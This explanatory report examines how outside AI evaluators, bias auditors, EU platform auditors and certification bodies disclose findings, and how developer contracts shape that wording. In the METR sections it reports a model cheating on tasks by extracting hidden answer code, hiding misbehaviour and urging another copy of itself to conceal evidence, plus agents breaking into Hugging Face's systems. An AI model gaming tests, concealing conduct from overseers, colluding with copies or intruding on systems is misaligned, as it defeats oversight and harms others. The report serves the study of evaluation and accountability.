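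Automatic scoring could make the problem worse. The *AI Transparency Atlas* used language models to judge whether documentation was complete. A card that another language model had filled in from a template might score well on such a test even if no one had checked it.

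## What do outside evaluators' statements say, and who controls them?

A developer can ask an outsider to test its model in response to the worry that nobody has checked its card. The public may then learn only that a test took place, or it may get a full report in the evaluator's own words, or something in between. How much it learns depends partly on how carefully the evaluator writes and partly on a contract that the public rarely sees.

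### From "external experts" to a published report

Brundage and colleagues surveyed how developers reported outside tests as of January 2026 and found little consistency, even among documents from the same company. In many system cards the developer mentions outside evaluators only in general terms and gives few details of their methods. In others it names the evaluator and summarises the findings. Sometimes the evaluator also publishes its own account, as METR and Irregular, a private evaluator, have done.

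The survey draws on published work where it exists and otherwise on the contributors' experience. Some of them work for METR or Apollo Research, another evaluator, so they know these arrangements first-hand but also have an interest in better terms. The contributors accept that some details are too dangerous to publish, but argue that this leaves many of the gaps unexplained.

A phrase like "external experts assessed the model" could describe several very different activities. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three. An outside laboratory may investigate a risk with its own methods. Reviewers may comment on OpenAI's methods and results without running the experiments themselves. Specialists may try the model on tasks from their own field and answer a survey about how much it helped. OpenAI treats red teaming, in which people try to break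 particular safeguards, separately. A virologist's opinion after trying the model is useful evidence but no substitute for a controlled test, and readers can't tell from the phrase which of the two they are getting.

OpenAI was more specific when it released gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. To estimate what a malicious user could achieve, it had trained the models to be as dangerous as possible, and outside reviewers suggested improvements to the method. OpenAI recorded which suggestions it adopted and why it rejected the others, so readers could see where it disagreed with the reviewers.

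Google DeepMind was the survey's example of a company that often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors. Brundage and colleagues added that outsiders usually cannot tell whether those assessors are free to discuss their work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* has since named Google, along with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, as a participant in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside these companies, so Google has let at least one evaluator disclose the relationship. This does not show that Google now names evaluators in its own model cards.

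### Three results for one model

An evaluator's own report can include awkward results that a summary would probably leave out. In June, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model. METR usually reports a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would take) that a model completes half of the time. This was hard to calculate for Sol because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

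METR's standard method is to count a cheating attempt as a failure. It published that result along with two alternatives.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | None stated |

The highest figure, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours, and the difference comes entirely from how METR scored the same attempts. The widest interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It explained that leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and that 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. A summary that gave only 11.3 hours and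 the name of the standard method would have been true, but it would have left out the other figures and METR's reservations.

Even so, METR said it did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research, or that the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, the category that covers AI speeding up its own development. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion therefore depends less on METR's own measurements than the words "independent external evaluation" might suggest, and readers can take this into account only because METR disclosed it.

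Sol had concealed some of its misbehaviour, and OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. The post says METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and shared these incidents, because the company would then probably notice worse tendencies too. METR might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. A weakness in METR's reasoning is that catching clumsy misbehaviour does not show how much skilful misbehaviour went unnoticed. METR accepts that a traditional test before release cannot settle this, because doing so would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

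OpenAI's own rating was stronger than METR's conclusion. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) that no model in the family reaches High, the level below Critical, for self-improvement. METR had only ruled out Critical. The two statements are compatible, but anyone who read them quickly might think that METR had confirmed OpenAI's rating.

A developer can also report an outside result accurately but change its emphasis. The Simula researchers complained that Anthropic's June card did this with the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5. The change matters more because the institute often has deeper access than other testers. Brundage and colleagues list its pre-release tests, and those of its US counterpart, among the few examples of such access.

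### Agreeing with the answer but not the argument

METR also reviews Anthropic's arguments about risk. In these reviews, METR checks whether the evidence supports the developer's claim, which is closer to an assurance engagement than reporting a set of test scores. But in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

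METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts from Anthropic for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered sabotage, meaning action a model takes on its own initiative that contributes to a later catastrophe. METR again received an unredacted report for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which summarises both the redactions and the argument. A reviewer who has read the full text can tell the public whether the redactions are reasonable, and Brundage and colleagues consider this a key safeguard against companies simply assessing themselves.

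The May 2026 review probably best illustrates why the form of an opinion matters. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it.

Much of Anthropic's evidence came from a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the important possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of it.

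METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The absence of reports is fairly weak evidence, since a company that had automated its research might not announce it. Summarizing the review as "METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion" would be accurate but would leave out almost everything that METR found wrong.

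METR published two versions of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the original and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, with an appendix on the differences. It recommended the original. Readers can therefore see what METR found before Anthropic had a chance to fix it. In the updated version, METR still made its main objection, that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

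### The November review

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covers the risk report Anthropic issued in August. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. Its main reservation was that it was "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

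METR's reservation is softer than an auditor's "except for". The word "plausible" does not commit METR to the claim that the models had crossed the threshold, or to any probability that they had. Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's staff, was more direct. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her as writing that a "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's policy seemed to have been passed already. The two statements do not conflict, because she was describing November and the review concerns the July models.

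Anthropic shared a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data with METR because the review was part of a larger study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic supplied the data over about 11 weeks, and METR also interviewed employees. METR published the study's results on the same day as the review.

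Some of those results are very specific. For example, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, by comparing how fast scores on Anthropic's own index of capabilities rose before and after October 2025. The system versions are harder to identify. METR refers to three unreleased models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, names that Anthropic gave it and does not use internally. METR says when Anthropic finished training each one, but readers may still be unable to match them to products that Anthropic later sells.

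Readers also cannot see much of the evidence. According to METR's statement, as translated into German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of what METR had found most informative. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing their content. In response, METR provided a table of important evidence showing what it could and could not discuss. It conceded that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, particularly because much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations.

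METR reported that it saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, among the most worrying findings in the report. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. A researcher who expects a shortage of computing power to slow progress therefore cannot check how METR dealt with that possibility.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot," in a response quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially valuable and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a reasonable argument for hiding a training technique. It is harder to assess for the evidence as a whole, because only people who have seen what Anthropic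 removed can judge whether a cut was necessary.

### How contracts shape the wording

The contracts behind these statements are mostly secret, and Brundage and colleagues report that even regulators can rarely see the terms on scope, access or publication. In November 2025, OpenAI published illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside evaluators, but it does not say which evaluator signed which terms.

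An evaluator's scope and access determine what it can draw conclusions about. By default, OpenAI gives evaluators models that it intends to release or considers ready for release. When a test requires it, they may also get the model's raw reasoning or a version that answers all requests, even harmful ones. Without that version, an evaluator may be unable to tell whether a model that refuses to answer a question knows the answer.

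Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely have more than a few weeks for an evaluation and often have only days. If a team finds no serious problem in four days, an accurate summary includes the time limit, because omitting it makes the result sound stronger. The evaluator may also be unsure which version it tested, because developers sometimes update a model halfway through an evaluation or substitute a weaker one without notice when their servers are busy.

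Confidentiality has the greatest effect on what an evaluator can write. Under one of the excerpts, an evaluator may publish research only if the use is non-commercial, the text discloses no confidential information and OpenAI has approved it in writing. OpenAI defines confidential information to include the outputs of any model version it has not released by the planned publication date, and anything the evaluator created or discovered by using such a version.

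Suppose an evaluator tests two versions of a model in May. OpenAI releases one in June but never releases the other, which has no safeguards. On a plain reading of the excerpt, the results from the version without safeguards would still be confidential in July, even though the model would be on sale by then. Those results may well be the best evidence of what the model could do if misused. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but the model will probably be obsolete by then.

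One of the excerpts also makes the agreement's terms confidential, so an evaluator may need permission to tell readers about any approval requirement in the agreement.

OpenAI says that it checks evaluators' drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy before publication, but the published clause requires OpenAI's approval without limiting the grounds for refusal. METR described the same gap in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and would not judge METR's conclusions, and the review did not lead METR to change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

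METR put a note on independence at the top of that post and explained the legal position in a footnote. This is more useful than a standard declaration of independence because it identifies a particular power the developer held. METR considers it very reasonable for developers to check that a report doesn't accidentally reveal sensitive intellectual property, and it thinks they will share more technical detail if they can rely on such a check.

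### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed that month also calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how to conduct it.

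In private, the companies were apparently asking for more control. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story from October, cites two unnamed people familiar with the talks who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to competitors. Proposals included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. One of the two people said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on.

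Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

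OpenAI's reply is hard to reconcile with the 2025 excerpts, which require written approval before any publication. The company may have changed its terms, or the words "full text" may still let it approve parts of a report. The definition of "confidential" matters more than which explanation is right. If it still covers everything an evaluator learns from an unreleased model, OpenAI could use a right to redact confidential information to remove most of a test's findings before publication.

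In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, how freely outside evaluators can publish depends on their tier. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and don't need approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and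 details of model architecture.

Anthropic cannot veto what the METR team publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing the redacted content, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Readers can therefore get an informed second opinion on redactions they cannot inspect.

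The lowest tier does not fit what Amodei said in September. Anthropic says new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to build a relationship with the company. That is a good reason to let Anthropic point out mistakes, but a right to comment would be enough. Anthropic can also hold back the reports of new evaluators, the ones whose independence the public knows least about. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, the law professor Evelyn Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

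A developer has influence even without a veto, because it decides whom to invite. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". In a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, evaluators asked for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

There is some evidence that this influence affects wording. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated an incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The Indian Express reports that the two groups also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that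 worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted and edited the report. A list of redactions would not have shown any of this, and readers know about it only because the investigators chose to disclose it.

### What evaluators have published under these terms

METR published three documents about Anthropic in the three weeks after the October announcement, but none came from the embedded team. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote one of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, about the August risk report. They had agreed to do the review before the announcement and worked under older terms. The other two were the reports of 5 November, which belong to a project that McCandlish describes as separate from the embedded evaluators.

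The documents still show how access and control can work together. The table compares two of them with the June post on OpenAI's model.

| Statement | What METR saw | What the developer could do | What changed before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its raw reasoning and a "railfree" version; OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | Review and approve the post; block conclusions that relied on non-public information | No changes that METR considered problematic |
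| Misalignment review, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part of it | No redactions; minor changes by METR |
| Study of research speed, 5 November | Extensive internal data; staff interviews | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic made no redactions to the misalignment review, over which it had the greatest legal power, but removed a great deal from the November study, over which it had less. This is probably because the misalignment review contained little sensitive material. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and call their review "relatively lightweight", while the November team had seen training data and forecasts that a competitor would want. If this pattern holds, evaluators with deeper access will have better grounds for their conclusions, but the public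 will see a smaller share of the evidence.

The embedded team has even deeper access, so the narrow categories for redaction will matter more to readers than the lack of a veto. METR has said its report will openly describe the scope of the work, the access it had and other limitations.

The other evaluators Anthropic has named are at an earlier stage. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, published a pilot review of the previous risk report and took on the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights afterwards. In September, Anthropic announced that Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would be its first embedded evaluator, but the two had not yet agreed on what Faculty could see or how it would report its findings.

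## What do bias audits, platform audits and certificates disclose?

METR and other evaluators of frontier models negotiate with each developer over what they may publish. In some other fields, a law or standard determines part of what is published. New York City tells employers which figures to post about their hiring software, the European Union gives auditors of large online platforms a report template, and certification bodies work from an international standard. These formats make certain facts public but leave important choices to the company or its auditor.

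### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

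The test is simple arithmetic, and DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the formula:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 60 of 150 women, their selection rates are 50 and 40 per cent, and the women's ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and again for combinations such as Hispanic women.

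US federal agencies have traditionally used a "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage. This is a rule of thumb rather than the legal test for discrimination, and Local Law 144 sets no threshold. If the tool had selected one fewer woman, the ratio would have fallen from 0.80 to 0.79, but the employer's duties under the city's law would have been the same.

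For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all candidates. The auditor can then test a tool without knowing the employer's cut-off, but this method can miss a large disparity near the top. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio of their scoring rates is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a third of men's.

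DCWP's rule includes a worked example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Of 12 Asian women, 25 per cent scored above the median, compared with 75 per cent in the highest-scoring groups, so their ratio was 0.33. DCWP doesn't comment on the figure or ask for a margin of error, although the ratio would have been 0.44 if one more woman had scored above the median.

### What employers must post

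| The summary must include | It can leave out |
|---|---|
| The date of the audit, and the date the employer began using the tool | The version of the tool, and the jobs the employer used it for |
| The source of the data, with an explanation | How much of the data came from this employer |
| The number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio for each group | Margins of error, and whether a ratio is acceptable |
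| The number of people whose sex or race is unknown | How the tool treated those people |
| The reason for excluding any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, with its numbers and its rate | An impact ratio for that group |

Most system cards would look vague next to the left column. But the choice of data can matter more than anything the employer has to publish.

Auditors should normally use records of how the tool treated real candidates. They can pool records from several employers, even if the employers were filling different kinds of jobs. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own records, but the rule sets no minimum share. If the auditor decides that there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use artificial test data instead. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, sets no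 standard for statistical significance and no requirements for test data, except that the summary should explain where the data came from. DCWP does not approve auditors.

According to the guide, Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool, or take any other action, if the audit seems to show discrimination. DCWP does remind employers that other laws prohibit discrimination.

Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also leave open whether the auditor should examine the tool alone, the whole hiring decision or some part of it. A tool could rank men and women evenly while the recruiters who read its rankings favour one sex. Cen and Alur add that the auditor decides how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

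### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of these audits. The team collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. Some of them work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning organisation, but they published their data and code for others to check.

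Three quarters of the reports used records of real candidates and 16 per cent used test data. For the other 9 per cent, the researchers could not tell which was used. One auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. Scores drawn at random from the same range favour a group only by chance, so that audit would have found almost any tool fair. In another audit, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

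At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* by Wright and colleagues (2024), found only nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386. The two results are closer than they look because a single audit can include more than 20 ratios, and one low ratio is enough to put it among the 53 per cent. Wright and colleagues also had only 13 different reports, all from the law's first few months.

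The formula divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54 per cent of the audits had at least one that did. This was usually because auditors disagreed about which groups to consider when finding the highest rate.

Missing data on candidates' race or sex is a more serious problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor lacked this information for some of the people the tool had assessed, and in several, people with missing data far outnumbered the rest. DCWP does not let auditors infer the missing details.

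Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x people are unknown, a group's true selection rate must lie between two extremes:

selected ÷ (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

The tool that selected 60 of 150 women and 100 of 200 men might also have assessed 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women it rejected, the women's selection rate would be 60 ÷ 200 = 30 per cent and their ratio to the men's rate would be 0.60. If all 50 were women it selected, the women's rate would be 110 ÷ 200 = 55 per cent, higher than the men's 50 per cent. In both cases the published ratio would be 0.80, with a note that the sex of 50 people was unknown.

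Among the audits that disclosed how many candidates had unknown demographics, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The researchers accept that the worst case is unlikely. The figure would be 28 per cent if those candidates had the same demographic make-up as the known ones.

Auditors and employers also left out information that the rule requires. The researchers could not find the date on which the employer began using the tool in 86 per cent of the audits, and a few audits did not name the auditor. In 62 per cent, the researchers could not identify the job, though disclosing it is optional.

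JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools made by HireVue, which sells interview and assessment software, and the figures seemed to come from the same analyses. The rule allows this if the employers pooled their data. But it means that a table of percentages can fail the transfer test, because JetBlue's results would be just as true on Citizens' website. A JetBlue candidate can learn from the audit how HireVue's tool treated a pool of people, but little about how JetBlue uses it.

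### Employers that post nothing

Most employers have posted no audit. In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audit reports and notices to candidates as a job seeker might, with up to 30 minutes for each employer. Across 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both. The employers all recruited Cornell graduates or offered well-known internships, so results might differ for other kinds of work.

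The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some don't use hiring software, and others may have decided that theirs isn't covered. The law applies if a tool's output is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell whether any of the rest are in breach.

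Local Law 144 does not penalise a low ratio, but an employer has a good reason not to publish one, because a candidate's lawyer could use it in a discrimination case. In a companion study, auditors described clients who had paid for an audit of a tool the law covers and then declined to post the audit. The published ratios are therefore probably more favourable than those from all audits would be.

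The legal risk has shifted since then. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, New York State amended its human rights law in December 2025 to recognise claims based on a practice's discriminatory effect, even without intent to discriminate. State courts had already largely accepted such claims. Federal agencies have moved in the opposite direction, after President Trump told them to give such cases low priority.

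Enforcement has done little to change employers' calculations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined DCWP's work on the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". A technology vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that DCWP reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. It also reports that the auditors made 12 test calls to report a problem, of which staff directed only three correctly, and that DCWP received two complaints in two years. The low number of complaints is not surprising if candidates rarely know that an employer has used one of these tools.

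DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DCI has a stake in stricter enforcement because it carries out bias audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

There are signs that enforcement is getting tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note to clients from November, describes a larger budget, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, but the note is mostly about pricing, subscriptions and customer service. More inspections would probably produce more audits, but they would not make the audits more informative, because the rules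 allow most of the weaknesses that Gerchick and colleagues found.

### Europe's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act requires auditors to reach a verdict, which New York's rules do not. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers how well they have met their duties under the Act, including those on recommender systems, the software that decides which posts, videos or products each user sees.

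The European Commission prescribes a template for the audit report. For each obligation, the auditor gives a conclusion and the reasons for it. The auditor must describe the criteria, tests and evidence, and explain how they reached reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels that accountants use. They must also state the materiality threshold, which is how serious a failing has to be to change the conclusion. If the auditor could not examine something, the report must explain why.

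The auditor can reach one of three conclusions:

- "Positive" means that the platform complied.
- "Positive with comments" means that it complied, but the auditor recommends improvements.
- "Negative" means that it did not comply.

The auditor then gives an overall opinion on the same scale, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If that opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to report how it will act on the recommendations, or to justify not doing so. The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. It can remove confidential passages from the public version, but regulators get the full text and the reasons for the cuts.

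"Positive with comments" means the auditor concluded that the platform met the obligation. It is easy to mistake for an accountant's "except for" wording, which means the accountant found a material problem.

Brown considers these audits evidence that accountants' assurance standards can work for algorithms. The Commission modelled its method on ISAE 3000, as Brown's firm, BABL AI, had lobbied it to do. But most of the requirements concerned procedure, such as whether the platform had a process for managing risks, documented its systems and followed its own policies. There are few recognised criteria for judging how algorithms behave, so each audit firm had to derive its own from the text of the law and decide what counted as sufficient.

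Two firms can therefore fill in the same template and mean quite different things by "positive". Article 27 of the Act, for example, requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main factors that determine what their recommender systems show.

> **Invented example.** A video platform's terms say that it recommends videos "based on your interests and the accounts you follow". In fact, the strongest factor in its recommendations is how long other people watched a video.

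| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The terms list the main factors in plain language | The terms list the factors that have the most effect on the rankings |
| Test | Reads the terms; confirms that the legal and product teams approved them | Changes one factor at a time in a copy of the system and measures how the rankings move |
| Evidence | The terms, approval records, two interviews | Results for 5,000 simulated users |
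| Conclusion | Positive | Negative |

Auditor A may have done nothing wrong. The Act does not specify how to identify a "main" factor, and an auditor might reasonably treat the platform's engineers as the best authority. Auditor B's approach gives users something closer to what they would want to know, but it requires much deeper access and technical skills that, according to Brown, few assurance firms have.

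The template requires auditors to report their criteria and tests, so a reader can find out which of these approaches an auditor took, but not from the list of conclusions alone. New York's rule instead has all auditors use the same formula, which makes their numbers look comparable, but it doesn't require anyone to decide what number would be acceptable.

### What an ISO certificate attests

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate contains much less than either kind of audit report. It typically gives the organisation's name, the standard, the dates, the certification body and the scope of the certification. The standard covers an organisation's management system, meaning its policies, division of responsibilities, and procedures for assessing risks, checking its own work and correcting mistakes. The certification body visits the organisation, reviews documents, interviews staff and confirms that the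 system meets the standard.

The scope is the part of a certificate to read first, because it describes, often in a single sentence, the activities, products or offices that the management system covers. A company could obtain a certificate that covers the team running its service for businesses but not the research group training its new models, and still truthfully say in its marketing that it is certified.

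Anthropic, one AI developer with such a certificate, announced in January 2025 that Schellman, an accredited certification body, had certified its AI management system. A customer can conclude that an outside body found the required procedures in place within the stated scope. The certificate cannot show whether a given Claude model is safe, because this kind of audit does not test models against a safety threshold. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter check each year, and a developer may release a dozen models in that time.

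Most of the information that would make a certificate useful to readers is in documents that companies generally keep private. The most useful is the statement of applicability, in which the organisation lists the controls it applies and justifies leaving out any others in the standard. Certificates often cite the statement's version number, so a large customer can ask for the right version, usually under a confidentiality agreement. The certification body's audit report records what its staff examined and where the organisation fell short of the standard. Companies also keep internal assessments of the risks and effects of their AI systems. Without these documents, a reader cannot tell whether an organisation passed easily or had to fix several problems first.

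A certificate is almost entirely boilerplate by the transfer test. That is reasonable for a document meant to confirm that an organisation met a standard, but it becomes a problem when someone offers the certificate as an answer to a question about a model. Brown argues that companies need both certification, for their governance, and assurance engagements, for technical claims about particular systems.

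### KPMG's scored card

The accounting firm KPMG offers a "system card" that is meant to cover the AI system itself. Unlike the system cards that AI developers publish, it grades a company's whole AI application, including models from outside suppliers, and gives it a score out of 100. KPMG's brochure *When trust in AI matters, system cards keep score* includes a specimen for an imaginary product called ExampleChat.

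ExampleChat scores 88, which KPMG labels "Very High". The card covers ten areas, from security (98) to sustainability (50). It gives no score for data integrity, which KPMG says "could not be tested as access to third-party model data sets was unavailable". Many of the reports in the *Audit Cards* survey lacked this kind of disclosure, and a certificate has no section for it.

The headline score does not reflect this gap, however. The other nine scores add up to 790, an average of about 88, so the headline score appears to be a simple average of the areas that KPMG could test. Leaving data integrity out has the same effect on the headline score as giving it 88. Counting it as zero would have lowered the headline score to 79 and the label to "High", but that would be too harsh, since an untested area may be sound. The card's key also uses "N/A" for scores from 0 to 40, so a reader who skips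 the explanation could mistake an untested area for a very bad one.

Eight of the nine components of the security score are rated "Very High". The ninth, the detection of backdoors (hidden instructions planted in a model), is rated "Low" because there was no mechanism for it and KPMG could not test it. If KPMG had scored each component on the card's own scale and counted them equally, the average could not exceed 94. The security score is 98, so KPMG must be weighting the components or using another scale, and the specimen doesn't show which. A buyer worried about backdoors would learn more from the note in the last column than from the 98.

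This card is a marketing sample, and a card for a real client may well explain more. KPMG intends the cards to be accessible to novices, the readers most likely to read no further than the total.

### When a company describes its own audit

Many people will see only a company's summary of an audit, which can easily omit the audit's scope. An early example is HireVue, which in January 2021 released an audit of its hiring assessments by ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. HireVue announced that, according to the audit, its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. At the same time, it said it had stopped analysing candidates' faces in video interviews, a practice criticised for years.

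Alex Engler, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the audit and objected that it did not support such a broad claim. ORCAA had looked at one use of the software, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. It had not examined the products that critics had been worried about, which were the facial analysis and the models HireVue built to predict how well someone would perform for a particular employer.

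HireVue said it had voluntarily commissioned an independent audit of a representative use of its products. It also said it had dropped facial analysis because its own research showed that visual data added little to what it could learn from candidates' words. Few companies were publishing such audits at the time, and HireVue had no legal duty to do so. Still, calling the use "representative" was a judgement, and customers with custom-built models would have needed to know that the auditor had not tested one.

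Local Law 144 has since made audits of hiring tools more common, but descriptions of them are no more careful. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor who wrote that an audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". As far as the researchers could tell, the public version of that audit omitted the number of applicants in each group and the number whose details were missing. Another audit used only test data and displayed its results on a dashboard in green, yellow and red, with every result in green.

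Drawing on a recent book by audit specialists, Diakopoulos (2026) writes in *Auditing AI Behavior* that a strong audit is clear about its scope, its thresholds and the limits of its data. One auditor in New York declared that tools had "passed" various standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by the same firm that described a tool as having failed. The city's Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so those standards came from elsewhere. In some of these audits, the auditor had no demographic data for the vast majority of the people the tool had assessed.

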